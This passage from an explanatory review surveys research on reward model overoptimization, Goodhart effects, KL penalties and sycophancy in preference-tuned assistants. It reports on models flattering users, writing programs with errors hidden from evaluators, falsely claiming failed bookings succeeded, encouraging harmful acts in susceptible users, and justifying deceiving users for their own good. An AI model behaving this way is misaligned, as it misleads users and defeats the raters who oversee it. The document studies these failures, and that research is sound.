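| 4 | 147 | 1.20 | 0.92 |
| 6.25 | 1,400 | 1.25 (peak) | 1.04 |
| 9 | 22,000 | 1.20 | 1.14 |
| 25 | 200 billion | 0 | 1.39 |
| 55 | out of reach | – | 1.48 (peak) |
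| 403 | out of reach | – | 0 |

Most of the gain comes early. Choosing the best of 16 answers, at 1.8 nats, already achieves 79% of the maximum gain from best-of-n. Best-of-n is also hard to push far past its peak, since each further nat multiplies the number of samples needed by about 2.7. Reinforcement learning does not have this constraint, because further training steps can keep moving the policy.

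In this example, reinforcement learning needs about 11 nats of KL divergence to match what best-of-n achieves with 4. This is consistent with Gao and colleagues' finding that reinforcement learning uses more divergence both while the gold score rises and while it falls. The two methods look much more alike when the gold score is plotted against the proxy score instead of KL divergence. In that plot, reinforcement learning starts with a larger gap between the two scores but peaks at a higher gold score.

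### What moves the peak

Larger proxies gave better results. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues could hold *a* constant across proxy sizes and let only *b* shrink as the proxy grew. Because the peak formula contains an exponential, a small drop in *b* has a large effect. In the invented case, reducing *b* from 0.2 to 0.15 would double the maximum gold reward to 3.0 and move the peak from 55 nats to 403.

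More comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000. Below that, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons improved the gold score substantially, but training four times on the same comparisons did not improve it. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) points out that developers can't always use a larger proxy, because proxies usually start from extensively pretrained language models.

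Policy size made surprisingly little difference when Gao and colleagues compared policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. The larger policy scored higher before tuning and gained less from it, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was almost the same. The more capable model did not exploit the proxy more, which supports the earlier distinction between capability and optimization against a particular reward. But two sizes, both small by current standards, can't establish a trend.

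They also varied the KL penalty, which they had set to zero in all their other reinforcement-learning runs. A higher penalty made training settle at a smaller divergence. At any given divergence, the penalized runs had a higher proxy reward but the same gold score as runs without the penalty, so the penalty had the same effect on quality as stopping early.

Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to training settings. PPO also limits how far each update moves the policy from its recent version, so even their runs without an explicit penalty had some restraint. They could not explain why this limit seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit penalty.

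### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

To explain the curves, Gao and colleagues use a taxonomy by Manheim and Garrabrant, who divide Goodhart effects into four kinds.

**Regressional.** The proxy equals true quality plus random noise, and selecting for a high score selects partly for lucky noise. If quality X and noise Z are independent, normally distributed and centered on zero, the expected quality of an answer with proxy score s is

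$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid X + Z = s] = s\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X) + \mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

If the noise has half the variance of quality, each extra point of proxy score brings two-thirds of a point of real improvement. The gain is smaller than it looks, but it never turns into a loss, so regressional effects of this kind can't produce a hump by themselves. (Other distributions of error can behave much worse.)

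**Extremal** effects occur when the relation between the proxy and quality changes outside the range of the training data. If longer answers were always better in the training comparisons, the proxy may keep rewarding length well after extra length has stopped helping. Gao and colleagues had seen this in other experiments, where optimized policies wrote very long answers to questions that called for short ones. They expect extremal effects to be the main cause of the decline and attribute most of the b term to them.

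In the **causal** case, a feature accompanies quality without causing it. For example, informative answers may tend to be long, but padding an answer does not make it more informative. In these experiments, causal effects would look much like regressional ones.

In the **adversarial** case, the policy actively manipulates the proxy. Gao and colleagues do not expect their results to show this, because their models were not capable enough to do it.

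### Repeated rounds with fresh labels

Extremal effects suggest a remedy: collect new comparisons on the tuned policy's answers, train a new reward model and continue. Gao and colleagues estimate the benefit from their formula for reinforcement learning. Suppose that k rounds each cover a distance of d/k, that a and b stay the same in every round, and that the distances add up. The total gain is then

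$$k \cdot \frac{d}{k}\left(a - b\log\frac{d}{k}\right) = d\,(a - b\log d + b\log k)$$

which is larger than the gain from a single round by bd log k. In the invented case, a single round that covers the distance to the peak gains 1.48, and four rounds over the same distance gain 3.53. The a term does not change, so fresh labels do nothing about regressional effects. The formula also can't hold for very many rounds, since it promises unlimited reward as k grows. Each round becomes so short that it falls in the region near zero where the original curve fails.

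Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested repeated rounds of RLHF. Their gold model had 7 billion parameters, the policy 410 million and most of the proxies 70 million. In each of four rounds, the current policy answered 1,000 instructions, the gold model labeled pairs of those answers, and the researchers trained a policy with PPO for 6,000 steps against a new proxy. After one round, the gold score fell below the untuned level once divergence passed about 200 nats. By the fourth round, the gold score stayed positive even at high divergence under several ways of reusing the earlier data.

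The best results came from training each proxy on all the comparisons collected so far and restarting the policy from the instruction-tuned model in each round. Gains flattened after the third round, and a little overoptimization remained after the fourth. Averaging the proxies' scores did not significantly improve on using the latest proxy alone.

When training continued from the previous round's policy, the policy overoptimized again in the second round, and its average gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. This does not quite test Gao and colleagues' estimate, which divides a fixed distance into short stages, because Wolf and colleagues ran every round at full length and their policies had already passed the peak when the new labels arrived. Their successful version differs from the estimate in other ways. It restarts the policy, so distances do not add up, and its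 gain comes from a proxy that improves with every round, whereas the estimate keeps a and b constant. In practice, fresh labels can repair a reward model more easily than they can repair a policy that has already exploited an old one.

### The same hump without a separate reward model

DPO also overoptimizes, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. They used DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, each at seven strengths of KL constraint. The gold score came from GPT-4's comparisons of the models' summaries with human-written ones.

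Under all three methods, performance rose and then fell as KL divergence increased. With a loose constraint, most 6.9-billion-parameter runs performed best within the first 25% of the training data and then got worse. The 1-billion-parameter model moved much further from its starting point and began to overoptimize almost immediately. The largest model showed little or no decline when trained with IPO.

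Model size therefore mattered more here than it did for Gao and colleagues. One likely reason is that in DPO the policy also serves as the reward model. A larger policy is also a larger proxy, and larger proxies overoptimized less in the earlier experiments.

Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted the DPO results with half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence. A quadratic in d, the square root of KL divergence, fitted about equally well, and that is the form of the best-of-n formula. The evidence that answer quality rises and then falls is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular equation.

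Rafailov and colleagues attribute the decline to the fact that the comparisons don't determine how much probability a policy should give to answers no rater has seen. Suppose a question has three possible answers, A, B and C, and the model before tuning gives A and B equal probability. One rater prefers A to B, another prefers B to A, and nobody judges C. The DPO loss depends only on how probable A and B are relative to each other, so any policy that gives them equal probability minimizes it, including one that gives almost all its probability to C. Real datasets cover a tiny fraction of possible answers, so training can raise the probability of a great deal of text that no rater has seen. In a small simulated problem with a single comparison, all three methods raised the probability of unseen sequences.

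### How much gain the comparisons can support

Gao and colleagues did not find a clean rule for how their constants depend on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias proposed one in September 2026, in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. Their theoretical model treats the gold reward of each possible answer as an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each answer is relevant to a given question with probability p. A policy with a KL budget of K nats, informed by M comparisons, can then improve on the base policy's average gold reward by at most

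$$\Delta \;\le\; \sigma\sqrt{2\,\min\{K,\; \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

K limits the gain however good the data are. For any positive number t, a standard inequality caps the gain at K/t + tσ²/2, and the smallest such cap is σ√(2K). The gain can therefore grow at most in proportion to d, which is consistent with the early rise of the best-of-n curve.

M limits the gain because M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to the question on average. The data carry no information about the other answers, so choosing one of them gains nothing on average. Even someone who knew the exact reward of every relevant answer in the data could do no better than pick the one with the highest reward, and the expected maximum of that many normal draws is at most σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

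Aouad and colleagues also prove that a policy can come close to the bound. They pick about √(2M) answers, compare every pair, and choose the highest-ranked answer that the question and the budget allow. For large budgets and datasets, this method gets within a factor of about √2 of the maximum. A similar guarantee holds when the labels contain Bradley–Terry noise.

Suppose that σ = 1 and one answer in 100 is relevant to a typical question. With 100,000 comparisons, the bound stops rising at K = 7.6 nats, where the gain is at most 3.9 standard deviations. With a million comparisons, it stops rising at 9.9 nats, where the gain is at most about 4.5 standard deviations. Ten times the labeling work therefore raises the maximum gain by 14%. A developer who follows this rule would increase the KL budget with the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

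The bound levels off and never falls, because it describes the best possible use of the data. The proxy in the proof scores each answer at its expected reward given the comparisons, so it never overrates an unfamiliar answer. Trained reward models do overrate unfamiliar answers, so a policy optimized beyond the useful budget can end up worse than one that stops there.

A 70-billion-parameter gold model labeled up to 300,000 comparisons on 1,000 prompts, and Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters served as proxies. The researchers tested each proxy on 128 new prompts with 8,192 answers each, selecting answers by best-of-n or by the exponential reweighting that gives the best policy under a KL penalty. They recorded the peak gold reward for each proxy and checked how it grew as the number of comparisons, M, rose from 600 to 300,000.

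With the smallest proxy, noiseless labels and best-of-n, a line in √log M explained 99.2% of the variation across ten proxies, compared with 99.0% for log M, 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. The √log M line also fitted best for the two larger proxies, while log M fitted very slightly better for the smallest proxy with noisy labels. Returns to more data clearly diminish quickly, but the results for the smallest proxy don't distinguish between the two logarithmic forms, which are nearly parallel over this range.

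Two features of the design limit the conclusions we can draw from the fit. The researchers increased M by adding prompts, always with 300 comparisons each, so the effect of more comparisons can't be separated from the effect of more varied questions. They also trained no policies. Both methods choose among answers that a fixed model has already written, which limits best-of-n to about 8 nats and rules out the step-by-step policy changes that distinguish reinforcement learning. Aouad and colleagues propose testing policy training and human preferences next.

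### Accurate judges that train worse policies

A reward model that agrees more often with the gold model on a fixed set of answers may still be worse to optimize against. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) used an online version of DPO to train policies to write stories. The policy keeps producing new pairs of stories, and a language model picks the better story in each pair. Their gold model had 32 billion parameters and learned from votes on Reddit stories.

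Some of the smaller judges gave a verdict immediately, and others reasoned in writing first. The reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge more often on fixed pairs of human-written stories. Yet in seven of eight matched comparisons, the policy trained with the non-reasoning judge reached the higher gold rating. The two kinds of judge were also trained differently, so reasoning itself may not be the cause.

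A policy's peak rating can be a poor guide to its quality after further training. In one run, a policy was trained against a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge whose own training had raised its accuracy from about 60% to 83%. The policy's gold rating (on the Elo scale, which chess also uses) peaked at 803 but had dropped to 501 by step 460. A policy trained against the untrained judge was rated 542 at that point.

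Against reasoning judges, the largest policy, with 8 billion parameters, peaked at around step 130, and the 4-billion-parameter policy at around step 320. The two smaller policies were still near their best when the recorded runs ended. The apparent conflict with Gao and colleagues' result on policy size may arise because they measured distance in nats, while Raychev and colleagues counted training steps. A larger policy could peak at the same divergence but reach it in fewer steps.

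Raychev and colleagues also varied the KL constraint for a judge without reasoning. The weakest constraint gave the best stories, with the peak gold rating rising from 357 to 1,122 as β fell from 0.1 to 0.002. The policy also moved further from its starting point. These runs were apparently still in the range where more optimization improves quality, so a strong penalty limited real improvement. A KL penalty can therefore be too strong as well as too weak, and the right strength depends on where quality peaks for a particular judge and policy.

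### What a gold score leaves out

The "gold" judge in these experiments is another trained model or, in the DPO study, GPT-4. It can make the same mistakes as the proxies, especially when both come from the same model family, as in the studies by Gao and colleagues and by Raychev and colleagues. In one of Raychev and colleagues' highly rated runs, 94% of the stories at the peak began with the same line. When a different model compared two pairs of policies that the gold judge had clearly separated, it chose the policy the gold judge had rated higher in only 42 of 80 cases.

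Gao and colleagues' gold model had learned from human labelers. If those labelers liked flattery, a policy that learned to flatter could raise both its proxy and gold scores, and the curve would show an improvement.

The curves also show only averages. Suppose tuning adds 0.5 to the quality of nearly every answer but makes one answer in 1,000 disastrous, with a gold score of −10. The average gain drops from 0.50 to 0.49, too small a change to notice on a graph. A developer who stops at the peak gets the highest average gold score, but a rare kind of bad answer may still have become much more common.

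Manipulation of the judge matters most for the oracle arguments, but Gao and colleagues exclude this adversarial effect. They caution that their laws may break down, perhaps abruptly, once models are capable of it. A smooth curve fitted to policies that could not deceive the reward model cannot be used to estimate at what point a more capable policy would start deceiving it.

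## Do lightly optimized assistants already learn to please or mislead their raters?

The most modest conclusion of the oracle arguments is that a system rewarded by judges learns to influence their judgments. It could do so without an escape plan or a self-fulfilling forecast. For example, an assistant could agree with a user's mistake because raters like agreement, or make errors that raters are unlikely to notice. Several research groups have looked for signs of this in assistants with ordinary preference tuning.

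Flattery in a tuned assistant does not by itself confirm the conclusion of oracle AI arguments. The model may have flattered people just as much before tuning. It may also give pleasing answers because similar answers scored well in training, without aiming to change what a rater thinks.

### Five early assistants

Sycophancy is the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, even when that makes the answer less accurate. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found it in all five assistants they tested, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When a user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. Accuracy fell by up to 27% when a user hesitantly suggested a wrong answer, and Llama 2's fell the most.

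The researchers then optimized answers against the preference model (another name for a reward model) that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2. They sampled up to 32 answers per prompt from a version of Claude 1.3 and kept the one with the highest score, which moves the policy by at most 2.5 nats. This made the model less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer or to repeat a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, however, the model became more likely to repeat mistakes about poems and to slant its feedback on a text toward the user's opinion. Sycophancy was already present when that training began, so pretraining or imitation probably contributed to it.

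Sharma and colleagues also tested the preference model on 266 common misconceptions. For each one, they instructed a model to agree with the misconception and kept the best of 4,096 replies. The Claude 2 preference model scored these replies above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation higher still, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored the sycophantic reply higher 45% of the time. A search this long can find high-reward replies that ordinary training may never reach.

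In a related test, the preference model chose among 4,096 replies from the instructed model. On the hardest misconceptions, its choice was sycophantic about 75% of the time, while a perfect judge of truth's choice would have been sycophantic about 25% of the time. So on roughly half of these misconceptions, the preference model scored a false reply above an available truthful one. Choosing by its scores still made the instructed model less sycophantic overall.

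### Why the same training can raise or lower sycophancy

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, offer an explanation for such mixed results. Take a question in which the user states something false. Let p be the starting model's probability of agreeing, and let g be the average reward of its agreeing replies minus the average reward of its correcting ones. If optimization is weak, meaning that β is large, the best policy under a KL penalty changes the probability of agreement by approximately

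$$\frac{p\,(1-p)\,g}{\beta}$$

The formula follows from the tilted policy when exp(r/β) is close to 1 + r/β. Suppose the model agrees 30% of the time before tuning, agreeing replies score 0.5 higher on average, and β is 1. Tuning then raises the rate of agreement by about 10 percentage points. If the model initially agrees once in 1,000 times, the increase is 0.05 percentage points. Light tuning therefore has its largest effect on questions where the model already often agrees and often corrects.

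While optimization is weak, the sign of g determines whether agreement rises or falls. Shapira and colleagues show that under stronger optimization, a few agreeing replies with extremely high rewards can reverse the direction. For example, suppose every correction scores 0.5, one in 100 agreeing replies scores 6, and the rest score 0. Agreeing replies have the lower average, and at β = 5 the best policy reduces agreement from 30% to 28%. At β = 1, where optimization is stronger, it raises agreement to 57%. A developer who sees light tuning reduce sycophancy can't assume that more of the same tuning will reduce it further.

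To see how often the reward favors agreement, the researchers took a set of factual questions on which the user was mistaken and generated 64 replies to each that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected them. Public reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. The researchers then applied best-of-n sampling to an instruction-tuned model. As the theory predicts, sycophancy rose with n on the questions where agreement scored higher and fell on the others. A PPO-tuned version of the model was also more sycophantic than the instruction-tuned one.

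So optimization against these reward models favors the correction on most questions. The weak conclusion holds for a substantial minority, and the reward model's scores on each question determine which ones.

### Sycophancy before preference tuning

Studies that begin with an instruction-tuned model can't measure what the earlier training stages contributed. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three open models whose developers had released a copy from each stage of training (*Don't Blame The Preferences*). The preference stage used DPO for two of the models and a related method, APO, for SmolLM3. Three tests measured how often a model abandons a correct answer under pushback, how often it sides with the user's opinions, and how often it flatters users who ask for personal advice. The table gives the percentage of sycophantic responses.

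| Test | Model | Pretrained | Instruction-tuned | After preference tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushback | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 |
| Pushback | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 |
| Pushback | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 |
| Opinions | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 |
| Opinions | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 |
| Opinions | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 |
| Advice | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 |
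| Advice | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 |
| Advice | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 |

Preference tuning increased sycophancy in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average, and reduced it in another four. The average change across all nine was an increase of 0.3 points. The big increases in flattering advice came earlier, between the pretrained and instruction-tuned models. OLMo 3's largest increase in agreement with opinions, 11.7 points, came after preference tuning, during reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

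These results don't fully rule out human preferences as a cause of sycophancy. Much of the demonstration data was written by other language models that had themselves been preference-tuned, so the models studied could have learned a tendency to agree by imitation. Yang and colleagues also measured sycophancy from the models' internal activations, and by this measure the preferred replies in the preference data were more sycophantic than the rejected ones for all three models. Training may therefore have pushed toward sycophancy even where the behavior declined. The models are also small, with 3 to 8 billion parameters.

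Yao, Parihar and colleagues argue in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) that earlier studies disagree partly because they measure two different behaviors. One is deference to a wrong claim that appears alongside the question. Every pretrained model they tested already showed this deference, and a professor's claim swayed the models more than a claim from a stranger who is usually wrong. We would expect this of a text predictor, since a professor's answer in a document is usually right.

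The other behavior is giving up an answer when the user objects. On a general-knowledge test, the three pretrained models that the researchers could measure mostly kept their correct answers after the user said, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." The finished assistants abandoned more than half of the answers they held loosely and between 6% and 52% of those they held most firmly. This tendency was already present after instruction tuning. DPO then reduced it in Tülu 3, but in OLMo 2 it increased at every stage.

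The pretrained models in Yang and colleagues' pushback test gave in much more often than the models in Yao and colleagues' study, but that test uses four increasingly forceful rebuttals, the last of which cites sources. Yao and colleagues' models faced a single objection with no supporting argument.

Yao and colleagues also caution that a low rate of changed answers may not mean resistance to influence. Post-training made a model's typical lead for its own answer over the next option two to twenty times larger. If a wrong suggestion shifts the log-odds by 2 points, it overturns a lead of 1 but not a lead of 5. A tuned model may therefore change its answers less often while giving a user's suggestion as much weight as before.

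### How much the preference data favor agreement

In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined three large collections of human comparisons. Raters preferred the more agreeable reply more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6 percentage points in Anthropic's HH-RLHF, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment. In all three, the two replies were most often equally agreeable. The preference for agreement was often strongest where the user was right.

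A low β can magnify even a preference this weak, as in the earlier example of raters who split 60 to 40. With ties divided evenly, a 10.6-point difference means that raters choose the more agreeable reply 55.3% of the time. At β = 0.1, the same calculation gives a policy that chooses it 89% of the time.

It also matters who rates the answers. Chatbot Arena collects votes from real users, while Community Alignment recruits annotators in five countries to study differences in values. On false moral or interpersonal claims, Chatbot Arena voters favored agreement by 23.4 points, whereas Community Alignment annotators disfavored it by 2.3 points. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias toward agreement is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, because that person often believes the false claim. The difference between the two datasets fits this conjecture,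 but the datasets also differ in other ways.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues also measured the effect of more training. They tuned Llama 3.2 3B Instruct with GRPO for up to 1,000 steps, using another language model as the judge. For each of 20 values, such as supportiveness, one run used a grading rubric that emphasized the value and another used one that emphasized its opposite. The table shows the average difference between the two runs in how often the model wrongly agreed with users.

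| Training steps | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.34 |
| 250 | 1.07 |
| 500 | 1.66 |
| 1,000 | 2.95 |

The effect grew throughout training but remained small. By the end, the model wrongly agreed 39.9% of the time with the emphasizing rubrics, 36.9% with the opposite ones and 37.9% with a neutral judge. All of these runs therefore started with, or quickly reached, a high rate of wrong agreement, which the rubrics changed only slightly. The researchers had also picked values that seemed likely to encourage sycophancy. With 20 values picked at random, some differences were reversed.

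Some of the rubrics called for the behavior almost explicitly. The social harmony rubric rewarded a model for avoiding contentious corrections "even when the user is factually wrong." A model that scores well under this rubric has met its criteria, and its training gives little reason to suspect a hidden plan to influence the judge.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

The best-known case outside the laboratory is an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company released the update on April 25, 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

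OpenAI attributed the sycophancy to a change in the mix of rewards. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In a passage that Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes, the company wrote that the changes weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check." This suggests that the model already tended toward sycophancy and that the primary reward had suppressed it. The new mix changed which answers scored best, so sycophancy could have increased without any more optimization.

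OpenAI also selected for user approval when it decided to release the update. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts that the company's offline tests missed the problem and some testers found the model slightly off, but users in A/B tests rated it well and the company released it. Krueger and colleagues' learners exploited their influence on users more when the researchers repeatedly copied the best performers. Choosing between model versions by user approval could have a similar effect over many releases, even if each version is only lightly tuned.

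The incident shows that optimizing for approval can make a widely used assistant noticeably worse for its users. It is weaker evidence that the assistant aimed to win approval, because an assistant that had learned to be supportive in nearly all circumstances would have behaved the same way without considering how a particular user would rate it.

### Errors that evaluators miss

A model can also mislead raters without flattering them. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) studies whether this happens under standard training, where the reward is not deliberately made easy to exploit. The researchers asked people to evaluate answers the model gave before and after RLHF, then compared those evaluations with the correct labels.

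This comparison can show whether tuning improved the work or only made it look better. Suppose that 50 of 100 programs are correct, 30 have an obvious bug and 20 have a hidden one, and evaluators miss only the hidden bugs. They approve 70 programs and judge 80 of the 100 correctly. Tuning could then either fix the 30 obvious bugs or replace them with hidden ones. Evaluators would approve all 100 programs either way, but their accuracy would stay at 80% in the first case and drop to 50% in the second.

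On the programming task, the tuned models learned to write partly incorrect programs that passed every test the evaluators had designed. Their programs were also less readable and contained fewer of the common errors that people usually check for.

Ordinary selection could produce all of this. A program with an error scores low if the evaluator finds the error and high if the evaluator misses it, so training favors errors that the evaluator misses. The model doesn't need to represent the evaluator's methods or intend to deceive anyone. Language models often write partly incorrect programs, so training would have had plenty of them to select from. For someone who relies on the evaluations, though, the result is much the same as deliberate concealment.

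### Tuning for persuasion

Some researchers have tuned models explicitly to influence people. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 participants, 707 political issues and 19 language models, some of them post-trained for persuasion. Post-training made models up to 51% more persuasive, and prompting up to 27%. These gains are relative, so a 51% gain would turn a 10-point shift in opinion into a 15.1-point shift.

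Prompting changes none of a model's parameters, so the model must already have had part of the persuasive ability. The researchers found that both methods worked by getting models to use information quickly and strategically. They also checked 466,769 claims made by the models and found that where the methods increased persuasion, they systematically reduced accuracy.

A reward for changing minds can explain this loss of accuracy even if the reward doesn't favor falsehood. If false claims sometimes persuade people and carry no penalty, optimization doesn't steer the model away from them. Ordinary preference tuning doesn't directly reward changes of opinion, so these experiments can't show how persuasive it makes an assistant. They do show that developers can substantially increase persuasion with existing methods when they target it, and that accuracy may fall even if nobody intends it to.

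### Manipulation aimed at susceptible users

A model tuned on paid raters' judgments usually has no information about the individual rater, so it can only learn what works on raters in general. When users do the rating, the conversation also contains information about the rater. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied this with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned model with safety training, and used separate language model calls to play the users and give ratings. They tuned the model with KTO, which resembles DPO but learns from single conversations marked good or bad. In each round, the current model talked to the users, and the researchers tuned it on the ratings to produce the model for the next round. They continued until the reward stopped rising.

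The simulated users asked for help in four settings:

- In therapy-style conversations, users wanted support for harmful desires such as drug use. The model learned to encourage them.
- In booking conversations, the booking tool failed where the user could not see it. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip.
- Users who were unsure about a harmful act, such as trying a cigarette, asked for advice. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks.
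- In political conversations, the model learned to agree strongly even with extreme views.

Before tuning, political flattery was common and the model gave some problematic advice, but it otherwise behaved almost entirely well. Tuning therefore did more here than amplify behavior that was already common. KTO explores only through random sampling, yet harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds and then became more extreme. The researchers suggest that KTO is good at detecting how subtle changes in initially harmless replies affect the reward. This resembles reaching a rare answer in stages, where rewarding each step makes more extreme behavior likely enough to sample.

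The advice setting also differs from InstructGPT's training in that the simulated user acts on the advice, has a good experience if the act was harmful, and then rates the conversation. The model's answer can therefore affect its reward by changing what the user does, which gives the model an incentive to influence the user's behavior. The researchers acknowledge that this setup is unrealistic.

The therapy experiments varied how many users would reward harmful encouragement. When only 2% would, the model learned to give those users harmful encouragement and behaved appropriately with nearly everyone else. It identified them from their descriptions, which might include a remark that implied gullibility, but the result also held when the descriptions didn't mention gullibility.

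A change this narrow would barely increase a KL divergence averaged over all users. If the starting model would encourage a susceptible user in 1 of 1,000 conversations, and the tuned model always encourages such users, who make up 2% of all users, the average rises by only 0.14 nats.

The harmful behavior also didn't show up in standard tests. After tuning with 2% of users susceptible, the therapy model scored no differently from the original model on sycophancy and toxicity. Mixing in safety data improved the model's test scores but did little to reduce the harmful behavior, even when safety data made up 75% of the training set. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped, but in the booking setting the model stopped lying about bookings and instead learned to steer users away from making them, which is harder to detect.

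Real users might reward less of this behavior than simulated ones. In exploratory runs, harmful behavior was no more common in conversations of up to ten turns than in those of one or two. Williams and colleagues attribute this to unstable training and expect better training methods to make manipulation more effective.

### Evidence of an aim

Of these results, the targeting of susceptible users looks most like an attempt to influence the rater, because the model's behavior depends on who will reward it. But a model with a fixed habit of encouraging people who fit a certain description would earn the same ratings.

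Williams and colleagues also asked a tuned therapy model to reason in writing before it answered. It nearly always justified harmful replies as good for the user, even in cases designed to make this difficult. Quite often it also wrote that it was willing to deceive users for the users' own good, and in rare cases it openly stated a harmful motive. Training had not involved any written reasoning, so the ratings had changed how the model explained itself as well as what it told users. The researchers decline to infer intent from this, because a model's written reasoning may not reflect the process that produces its answer.

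The evidence for a habit is clearer in the pushback experiments. If an assistant weighed a user's objection as evidence, it would give up loosely held answers much more readily than firmly held ones. Yao and colleagues found that when the user replied with a wrong alternative, OLMo 2 switched to it on all of its most firmly held answers at each stage of post-training, and two other finished assistants did so nearly every time. They describe this as compliance. Qwen2.5's assistant switched on only about a quarter of its firmest answers, so post-training doesn't always produce the habit.

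An assistant that aims to please should also adapt to new information about a user without further tuning. Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a short profile of the user before each question and measured how often 14 models wrongly agreed. A profile that matched the user increased wrongful agreement in every model, by 7 points on average and by as much as 21 in GPT-4o Mini, while a profile of someone else made little difference. This result is expected from a model that tries to please, but also from a text predictor, because in human writing a sympathetic reply usually fits the person it addresses.

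## When does a KL penalty protect against errors in the reward?

Developers penalize KL divergence because they expect the reward model to misjudge some answers. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, gives the usual explanation that the penalty keeps the policy near the answers the reward model was trained on, where its scores should be most reliable. How well this works depends partly on how large the reward model's rare mistakes can get.

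### Light and heavy tails

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, write the proxy reward U of an answer as its true value V plus an error X. Their results turn on the upper tail of the error, meaning how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. Adult height has a light tail, and nobody is three times as tall as the average person. Wealth has a heavy tail, and a few people own many thousands of times the average. Formally, X is heavy-tailed if

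$$\lim_{x \to \infty} e^{tx}\,P(X > x) = \infty \quad \text{for every } t > 0$$

so that the chance of an error above x falls more slowly than any exponential. Normal and exponential distributions are both light-tailed.

If the base model's rewards are heavy-tailed, Kwa and colleagues prove that some policy has an average proxy reward as high as you like and a KL divergence as close to zero as you like. To construct one, choose a high threshold t and raise the total probability of answers that score above t to c/t, for some constant c. These answers score more than t each, so together they contribute more than c to the average. If the base model gives them probability p(t), the divergence is roughly

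$$\frac{c}{t}\,\log\frac{c/t}{p(t)}$$

Under a heavy tail, log(1/p(t)) grows more slowly than t, so the divergence shrinks to zero as the threshold rises.

Suppose that the base model's error exceeds x with probability 1/x² for any x above 1, which gives an average error of 2. With c = 5, the construction gives:

| Threshold | Base model's chance of exceeding it | Tuned model's chance | Average error after tuning | KL (nats) |
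|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 5% | 11.9 | 0.26 |
| 1,000 | 1 in a million | 0.5% | 12.0 | 0.038 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 million | 0.05% | 12.0 | 0.005 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in a trillion | 0.0005% | 12.0 | 0.00007 |

With exponential errors, where the chance of exceeding x is e⁻ˣ, the same construction requires a KL divergence of 4.8 nats at a threshold of 100 and 5.0 at 1,000. Raising the threshold further never makes the divergence small.

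The extra proxy reward in the table is all error. A companion theorem shows that if true value is light-tailed, its average can rise only slightly when the divergence is small. The policies in the lower rows therefore have a high proxy reward and are no better than the base model, which Kwa and colleagues call catastrophic Goodhart. (The name is rather stronger than the result, which describes a failure to improve and not necessarily a disaster.)

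The theorem shows that such policies exist, but training might not find them. Under heavy tails, the sum Z(x) in the formula for the tilted policy is infinite at every β, so the penalized objective has no best policy and the outcome depends on the training process. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and divergence would both grow large, which might raise true value too. They are more pessimistic about a fixed KL budget. Once the average reward is large, a policy that has used its whole budget can increase reward most by making its rare exploits more extreme, and this can make its ordinary answers worse.

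A short training run samples few answers, so it will probably never sample one above the threshold of 1,000. This can also protect the assistant from errors in the reward where the KL penalty would not.

### Light tails and independent errors

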